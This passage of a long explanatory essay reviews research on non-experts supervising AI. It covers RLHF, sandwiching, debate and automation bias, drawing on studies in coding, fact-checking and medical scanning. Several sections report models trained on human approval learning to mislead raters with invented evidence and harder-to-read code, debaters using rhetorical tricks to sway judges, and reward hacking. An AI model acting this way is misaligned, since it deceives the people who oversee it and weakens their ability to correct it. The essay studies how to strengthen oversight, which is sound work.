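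Beginners now also send finished code changes to curl. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), Stenberg suspects that some contributors paste in long AI explanations because they don't understand what their agent has produced. The project now limits each person to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

In November curl received 45 reports directly from a scanning service run by Anthropic, with no beginner in between. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The share of vulnerabilities was lower than in April, partly because the project had raised its standard for what counts as one. Three of the other four reports did not describe bugs. The fix proposed in the last one would have replaced correct code with a version that had the vulnerability the report warned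 about. The maintainers recognized the mistake. A beginner given the same advice about her own program might well have made the change, and the program would probably still have seemed to work.

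## Non-experts supervising AI systems

AI developers face a problem similar to the beginner's. They need people to judge what their models produce, both to train the models and to check them before release. For a growing share of tasks, those people couldn't do the work themselves, an arrangement called non-expert oversight.

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people rating a model's answers or choosing the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate any new answer. They then adjust the original model until it gives answers that the reward model scores highly. People see only a small fraction of the answers, but their mistakes affect the rest. If raters tend to approve answers with a certain flaw, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training produces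 more of them.

Non-expert raters can supervise an AI system when they have to pick the more helpful of two short paragraphs. But in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and an ordinary rater could read all of such a proof and have no idea whether it was right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) mention OpenAI's result in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and point out that evaluating scientific work often takes more than checking a final answer.

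### The sandwiching test

It is hard to measure how well non-experts supervise a model if nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe these steps:

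1. Researchers pick a task that experts do well, and a model that has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.
2. People who lack that knowledge try to get good work out of the model. They can question it, retrain it or have it argue against itself, but they get no help from experts, not even from what experts have written.
3. They stop once they are convinced that the model does the task well.
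4. Experts examine the results and compare them with what the model does under the experts' own careful supervision.
5. The researchers change the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that works at the first attempt, because with a more capable model there may be no expert to point out failures.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical text. They might ask the same question in several ways and accept an answer only if it stayed the same. Doctors would then judge the advice. The 2026 paper *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the same division of roles to coding, with people who can't program directing the model.

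The Oxford experiment with medical scenarios had almost this structure, except that the laypeople were trying to decide what to do, not supervising a model.

### The first results

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022 with a chatbot far weaker than today's. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the study used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. Five participants answered 100 exam questions on specialized subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question.

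| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which was encouraging for a method as simple as conversation. The researchers excluded one participant from each group who had beaten the model without help, since neither was a novice in the required sense. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. This seems to have mattered little, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

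But participants could have reached the same score with a much simpler method than careful supervision. Suppose they knew the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Alone, they would score about 57%, as they did. If they instead kept the answers they knew and copied the model on the others, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755, since the model got 57% right when asked directly. That is almost exactly the observed result.

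The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on those they do, so the close match is partly luck. Still, people and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if nobody notices any of the model's mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspected the same thing when they reanalysed the data. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern gives no sign that questioning the model further helped. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the benefit will shrink as models acquire all of their overseers' knowledge.

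On the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, while participants scored 77%. The difference could be due to chance, but on these questions participants could also check the model's claims independently. Some asked it for a quote and then searched the story for it.

### Training on human approval

In these experiments the model stayed the same while people questioned it. Training a model on people's ratings changes it, and it may learn to produce mistakes that raters accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how raters judged two small models before and after such training.

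One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The other model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each task, because they had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

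For the stories, 35 raters had three minutes per question and could look at the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. The table covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
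| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, the raters therefore caught 35% of wrong answers, down from 59%, although they were no less careful. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Overall, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were right barely changed.

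After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments no longer supported one answer at the start and another at the end. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first of these tests, but some from the trained model passed all of them.

The raters were not novices. Most of those who read the stories were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programmers knew Python well. The study did not test less skilled raters, who would presumably have accepted at least as many mistakes.

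However, the training had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were never given the stories. The story model could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on whether the answer fit the story, so it could improve mainly by sounding better.

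The critics reran one of the three cases with a newer model and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had hardly moved. With incomplete stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall. The critics did not repeat the part with human raters, so it is unknown whether the newer model's remaining mistakes became more convincing.

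The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers make sure the model can see the question. It is more relevant when whoever gives the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was a realistic part of the design, and non-expert raters do often lack the information they need. The critics don't dispute the general risk, and note that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

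### Fact-checkers with an AI's explanation

Explanations can mislead people even without training that rewards approval. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true, using one of five kinds of help. Half of each worker's claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. The explanations came from an early version of ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

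| What workers saw | Right answers where ChatGPT was right | Right answers where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, workers were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers did worse with its explanation than with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

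Arguments for both sides made workers less inclined to follow ChatGPT but didn't help them tell its errors from its correct answers. Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong rose from 35% to 56%, but they also went against its verdict more often when it was right, in 27% of cases instead of 13%. Their *d′*, which measures how well they distinguished errors from correct answers, was about 0.75 in both cases. Workers did slightly better with the passages, with a *d′* of about 0.9, but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

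Recchia and colleagues found something similar with a stronger model. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people could check GPT-4's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Some also had GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims, which didn't help either.

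### Debate between two models

Two-sided arguments may work better if each side can respond to the other. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an oversight method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case. A person who couldn't answer the question alone then decides which side is right. The method assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

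*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested non-expert supervision with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI models could read but the human judges could not. In each debate, two models argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked every quote that matched the story word for word. Judges choosing between two answers were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser, and 88% with a debate, about as often as people who had read the story.

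The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 50%. Real models are usually right more often than that, so the single adviser was easier to beat than simply trusting a good model would be. But in tests with AI judges, more persuasive advisers lowered the judges' accuracy while more persuasive debaters raised it, so the choice between an adviser and a debate mattered more as the models became more persuasive.

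The judges in this experiment lacked information but had the skill to understand it, so they could use a verified quote as an independent check. A layperson judging a debate about a drug interaction might see a genuine quote from a medical journal and still not know what it implies.

Debate has been less successful without a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly in such cases. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when a single adviser argued against what they already believed.

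Carro and colleagues then tried debate on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three short turns each. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

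These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 of the 92 people in the debate group. That group happened to start well below the adviser group, so some of its gain could be a return to normal. But another 127 people read debates before they discussed them in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. Debate probably helped, but about 39% of people across the two groups still chose the false statement after a debate, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

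Group discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate. Combining their separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%.

A debater could also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, faulty logic or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of readers could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

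Tricks may have less effect on average outside the laboratory, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But they also told the models which tricks to use, and models trained to win might find more effective ones.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with that side going first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it went first may have been easier, so the effect of speaking order is uncertain.

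Developers can save money by having a weaker AI judge the debates. Carro and colleagues found that reading the debates helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. They also describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers want. That study compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI's feedback, so it doesn't show what human judges would catch.

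### The model's two best answers

A simpler way to present alternatives is to show people the model's two most likely answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, as part of a larger search for tasks on which people could improve on a modern model, GPT-5-mini. They recruited more than 420 non-experts and collected 1,886 questions, including ones on general knowledge, long texts and spotting deception.

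On the main test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so knowing exactly when to take their answer would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers used the model's and the people's confidence to decide whose answer to take, and reached 69.3%.

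They then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two best answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's first answer was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

On so few questions, these gains amount to about eight and four more right answers, so the second answer may have helped a little. Unlike Si's fact-checkers, who saw a single explanation, participants did not do worse when the model was wrong. But they tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right.

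The results on deception matter most for oversight. In judging whether an AI was pursuing a hidden goal in one set of conversations, people were right 83% of the time and the model 82%. People were better at noticing social manipulation and the model at noticing technical threats, so combining the two could catch more than either alone. However, across the three deception tests, the model's confidence didn't predict its errors, so it couldn't be used to decide when to ask a person.

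Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into smaller parts and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised accuracy on the long texts by 25 points but did not help with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice but none to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### When errors are rare

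The AI was often wrong in most of these experiments, from 22% of the time in the fact-checking study to half the time for the single advisers. A good model would make far fewer errors, so even if overseers judged its answers equally well, a larger share of their warnings would be false alarms.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, catching 20% of the errors and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound outputs. Her *d′* is about 0.8, slightly higher than that of the fact-checkers who read explanations.

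| | 50 errors in 1,000 | 10 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 8 |
| Sound outputs flagged | about 48 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 17% | about 4% |

In the earlier symbols, the share of flags that are correct is *ec* / [*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*]. The overseer is equally skilled in both columns, but when the model makes a fifth as many errors, her flags are correct only about a quarter as often. For half of her flags to be correct in the second case without catching fewer errors, she could wrongly flag at most about one sound output in 500.

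Her flags would still help decide which outputs an expert should check. In the first case, an expert who checked the 58 or so flagged outputs would find ten errors, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. In the second case, the expert would find two errors, compared with about half an error on average in a random sample. But four fifths of the errors would get through in both cases, and an overseer who hears that 25 of her last 26 warnings were false alarms may well stop giving them.

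The same judgements would work much worse as a training signal. If the model made 50 errors, training would reward it for 40 of them and penalize it for nearly 50 sound outputs. Developers could reduce random mistakes by averaging many people's ratings, but that wouldn't help with errors that nearly everyone misses.

### What carries over from guided novices

Neither the nurse with the heart scanner nor the person who rates a model's medical advice has an answer of her own to compare with the AI's. But wrongly approving the AI's output does more damage in training, where the model may learn from the mistake, than in the clinic, where it affects one patient.

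The scanner's mistakes also don't adapt to the nurse, because nobody trained its model to win her approval. Training a language model on ratings mainly removes the errors that raters notice. For example, if a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which raters catch 70%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, they catch 40% overall. If training then removes 45 of the obvious errors and five of the subtle ones, the model makes half as many errors, but the raters catch only 16% of them, although their skill hasn't changed.

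A catch rate measured before training can greatly overstate how many errors overseers will catch afterwards, even if the model doesn't intend any deception. Similarly, if researchers test overseers by planting the kinds of mistakes that people have noticed in the past, the overseers will seem better than they are at catching the mistakes that remain.

Overseers, however, can have more time and help than the nurse, who has a few minutes and must hold the probe while a patient waits. A developer can give overseers a whole day, let them run the code or search the literature, and have a second model argue against the first. Several people can also judge the same output. In Bowman's reading task, a weighted vote among four people who each used the model was right 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the average participant.

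More time and tools are not enough by themselves. Wen's students could run the programs they judged, and Recchia's participants could search the web. Help seems to work best when it gives people evidence they can understand that doesn't come from the model, such as the verified quotes in Khan's debates. For much specialized work, finding evidence that a layperson can understand may be the hardest part.

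The nurse also has a cardiologist who can judge her clips, and the sandwiching test likewise depends on experts who can judge the model's work. Once no expert can do that, developers can only assume that a method which passed the test still works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption, describing a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but the success rate of all four games fell as the model grew stronger.

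## What lets a novice notice an error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traced step by step how people catch or miss an AI's mistakes. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible error, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error that passed the tests, such as ignoring refunds in a billing program. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

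Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 about 79% of the time. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the supplied tests, though often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work. A check produced evidence of the error in 35 cases, and the person recognized it in 30 of them. About four fifths of the misses happened because the person never ran a check that could have revealed the error.

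The table compares this experiment with cases from earlier sections. The feedback column shows when people doing such work would normally learn the outcome, which may differ from the timing in the study.

| Who did what | Kind of error | Independent check | Outcome feedback | Catching measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses took heart scans | False approval | Example picture, hard to use without training | Hours or days later | No | 69 and 5 false approvals left in two trials |
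| Students watched gauges with an automated aid | Missing alert or wrong directive | Accurate gauges in view | Within seconds | Yes | 59% and 35% caught |
| Radiologists with about five months' experience rated mammograms | Wrong rating | Own reading | Months or years later | Partly | 20% rated correctly |
| Junior residents read brain scans | False mark | Own reading | Weeks later or never | Yes | 7 of 30 harmless spots called clear, against 19 without AI |
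| Untrained people judged tutors' praise | Wrong label | Own opinion | Seldom | Yes | 20% caught |
| Members of the public asked chatbots about symptoms | Wrong or incomplete advice | Little beyond facts they already knew | Hours later or never | Indirectly | Barely better than chance at choosing among suggestions |
| Lawyers and laypeople filed court papers | Invented case | Public search | Weeks later | No, only misses recorded | 2,184 decisions listed |
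| Mostly students wrote security-sensitive code | Silent security hole | None they could easily use | Perhaps never | No | 3% to 36% of answers secure, depending on the task |
| Beginners used a coding agent | Silent error | Tests of their own | Perhaps never | Yes | 17% caught |
| Online workers checked facts | Wrong verdict | Wikipedia passages, for some | Seldom | Yes | 35% right with the AI's explanation, 54% with passages |

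We can't use the catch rates to rank the groups, because the errors varied widely in difficulty. Researchers have mostly measured how often people catch errors when they have some answer of their own to compare with the AI's. Nobody measured the catch rate for the nurses, who had the least to compare with.

### Knowledge of the task

In the coding experiment, beginners caught 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners, but the brain scan results suggest the same pattern. Among the programmers, experience with AI agents made no difference to how many errors they caught.

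Knowledge helped less in the tutoring study. Chen and colleagues found that when participants saw only the AI's label, untrained people misjudged 76% of the replies it had mislabeled, and tutors misjudged 66%. When the label came with written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Knowledge also didn't keep specialists from missing cancers that their software had failed to mark.

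The particular error seems to have mattered at least as much as the programmer's skill. Participants fixed 75% of the silent errors in the billing task but only 8% in another task. A person could expose the billing error by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. Anyone who has returned a purchase knows what the answer should be. A novice may therefore do well if she knows what the result is for, even if she can't judge how the AI produced it. The nurse knows what a heart scan is for, but she has difficulty because she doesn't know what a good one looks like.

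### Cues that need no expertise

Some signs of error are obvious to anyone, such as a failed test or two instructions that contradict each other. The students at the gauges had the most obvious cue in the table and the highest catch rate, 59%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants also readily identified the visible errors, but the comment beside the failed tests had told them what was wrong.

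People can see a clear sign of an error and still explain it away, as Steven Schwartz did when he couldn't find a court case that ChatGPT had invented. In five of the 35 cases where a check exposed a silent error, the programmer looked at the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

The lack of a warning can also mislead people. One participant said of the supplied tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A nurse might draw the same conclusion from a rising quality meter. None of the studies in the table included a physically impossible instruction, such as an arrow that keeps pointing left after the probe has reached the edge of the chest. Most nurses would probably notice one, but nobody has tested this.

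### The cost of checking

People may skip a check because it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research that found explanations keep people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. This could explain why the fact-checkers did badly with ChatGPT's explanations, which were easy to read but no easier to verify.

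Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

But the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. When the software gave no warning, people missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software, and the effect was significant in both simple and complex cases. In the coding experiment, people nearly always made some effort to check, so an easier check would have helped only if it was also the right one.

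Rarer errors take longer to find. Suppose a nurse spends one minute checking each automatically recorded clip and catches half of the false approvals. She would spend about half an hour checking for each one she caught at Caption Guidance's error rate, and more than ten hours at HeartFocus's. A nurse could reasonably stop checking after a week without finding an error.

### How often the guide errs

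If rare errors discourage checking, people should catch a larger share when errors are common. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

A recent failure may have a similar effect. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Participants who met the silent error before the visible one fixed 39%, so a return to usual carelessness after a success would not explain a rate as low as 1 in 11. The difference between the first two groups remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and chance may explain much of the difference.

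*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond when they can see every error. Each of 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

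| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid only slightly less. The expected reward fell by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, while bids fell by six cents. Participants also had to write the instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability. Failures on easy diagrams did not discourage people significantly more than failures on hard ones.

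These participants saw the intended diagram beside the AI's version, and then a summary with the percentage of errors, so they didn't need to detect errors themselves. If a guide is wrong 30% of the time and a novice catches one error in ten, she sees it fail about 3% of the time. She may respond sensibly to the failures she sees and still trust the guide far too much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that users can't see, though even a visible failure rate of 50% lowered bids only modestly.

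How often the AI errs thus affects people mainly through the errors they recognize. Recognizing an error depends on having a check that would reveal it and knowing enough to choose that check. A remedy can supply the check, give people a reason to use it, or reduce the number of errors that reach them.

### Deciding before the AI answers

Some remedies only make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, four ways of presenting advice changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

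Designs that delay the AI's answer produced better results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. One design made participants decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

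| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

By these figures, people with the forcing designs were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately, but they resisted a good deal more of its bad advice. Their *d′* was about 0.5, compared with 0.2, so they seem to have been somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the system more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption of this kind can add mental effort and hurt performance.

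The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. None of them brought people back to the 49% they scored alone. Seeing the suggestion immediately lowered their score on those meals by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. Most people know something about food, but a nurse whose own judgment of a heart scan is close to guessing has much less to recover.

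Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also leads people to keep some wrong answers. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a design in which people judged whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their judgment. People kept their correct answer against wrong advice 84% of the time, but kept their wrong answer against correct advice 41% of the time. Their overall performance did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice alongside the faces.

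Confidence affects who benefits from deciding before seeing the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 decisions in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. The sample had only 27 people, but the result suggests that an unsure novice may still switch to the AI's answer after deciding first.

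A guided scanner could still use the idea by hiding the quality meter until the nurse has said whether she thinks the picture is good enough. This would add a few seconds per view and would also record her own judgment.

### Meeting failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures beforehand makes people more watchful. The analysis covered 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but each appeared only after a click and disappeared after ten seconds.

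All the students heard that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid worked properly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. Experiencing one failure during the test had apparently helped the first group about as much as experiencing failures in training had helped the second.

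At the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and this time 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Experience with missed alarms had taught them to watch for more, but not to doubt a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse. False diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. A nurse who has practiced with wrong arrows may therefore still accept a false approval.

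One in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis did so even after looking at every reading needed to refute it.

The training was also long, with two four-hour sessions for each student, the first on finding and managing faults by hand. Guided scanning appeals to hospitals partly because nurses can start after a few hours of instruction. The students had learned enough to diagnose faults themselves when the aid failed, which a novice with so little instruction might not manage.

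In the coding experiment, participants saw which of their programs were correct after three tasks. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They checked about as often, but more of their checks exposed the error, and they recognized it more often. The feedback may have taught them where to look. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant saw the results of the first half before starting the second.

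*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is more consistent with the 74% who followed the false diagnosis than with the students who learned to catch missed alarms. These findings suggest that training can reduce specific errors if it exposes people to them, and that a general warning does much less.

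### Displayed uncertainty

Reading a display of the AI's confidence takes almost no effort, but the results are mixed. One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Displaying the AI's past performance seemed to make people rely on it more, even when it was wrong.

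Making an aid's workings more visible may not help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose between two maneuvers with advice from an automated aid. They followed 75% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones, so they had some sense of when it was wrong. Those with a more transparent version of the aid followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

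An AI's confidence figure is not an independent check on its guidance, and it can't reveal errors the AI makes with high confidence. Even an accurate figure helps a novice only if she has another way to handle doubtful cases, such as calling a colleague.

### Abstention

If an AI withholds guidance when it is uncertain, the novice doesn't have to notice the errors it would have made in those cases. In the example of 100 scans with six guidance errors, suppose the software withholds guidance on the ten scans where it is least certain, and those ten include four of the six errors. The nurse then encounters two errors in the other 90 scans. If the software had guided all 100, she would have had to catch four of the six errors herself to get the same result. However, ten patients now need another way to get a scan, and the guidance for six of them would have been fine.

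A novice also needs to know what to do when the guidance stops. In the HeartFocus trial, nurses probably recorded clips manually when the software had found nothing good enough, and about 60% of those clips were unusable. In places without a sonographer, patients may get no scan if the guidance stops.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested whether an AI that sometimes withholds advice changes how people respond to the advice it does give. In the October 2026 experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

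| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Having the AI abstain from some recommendations made self-rated experts more willing to accept its advice. They also reported less mental effort, perhaps because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. People less confident in their expertise reported no change in effort, and their drop in acceptance was small enough to be chance. Self-rated expertise predicted how people responded, but actual accuracy did not.

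The less confident group showed no sign of assuming that any advice the AI gave must be safe. If anything, when the AI sometimes stayed silent, they became less likely to accept the advice it did give. But all of that advice was sound, so nobody had an error to catch. The AI also stayed silent at random, so people couldn't learn which decisions were hard for it. A better test for novices would withhold advice where it is likely to be wrong, leave some errors in the rest, and count how many of those errors people catch.

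### Whether the ability grows or fades

Someone who works with AI guidance for years may learn its weak points, or may gradually lose the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The studies below measured how often doctors found growths without the software, not how often they caught its mistakes. But a doctor who can't find a growth unaided is unlikely to notice that the software has missed it.

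Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

The study was not randomized, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might have found less because the extra work left them tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests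 they may have changed their habits instead.

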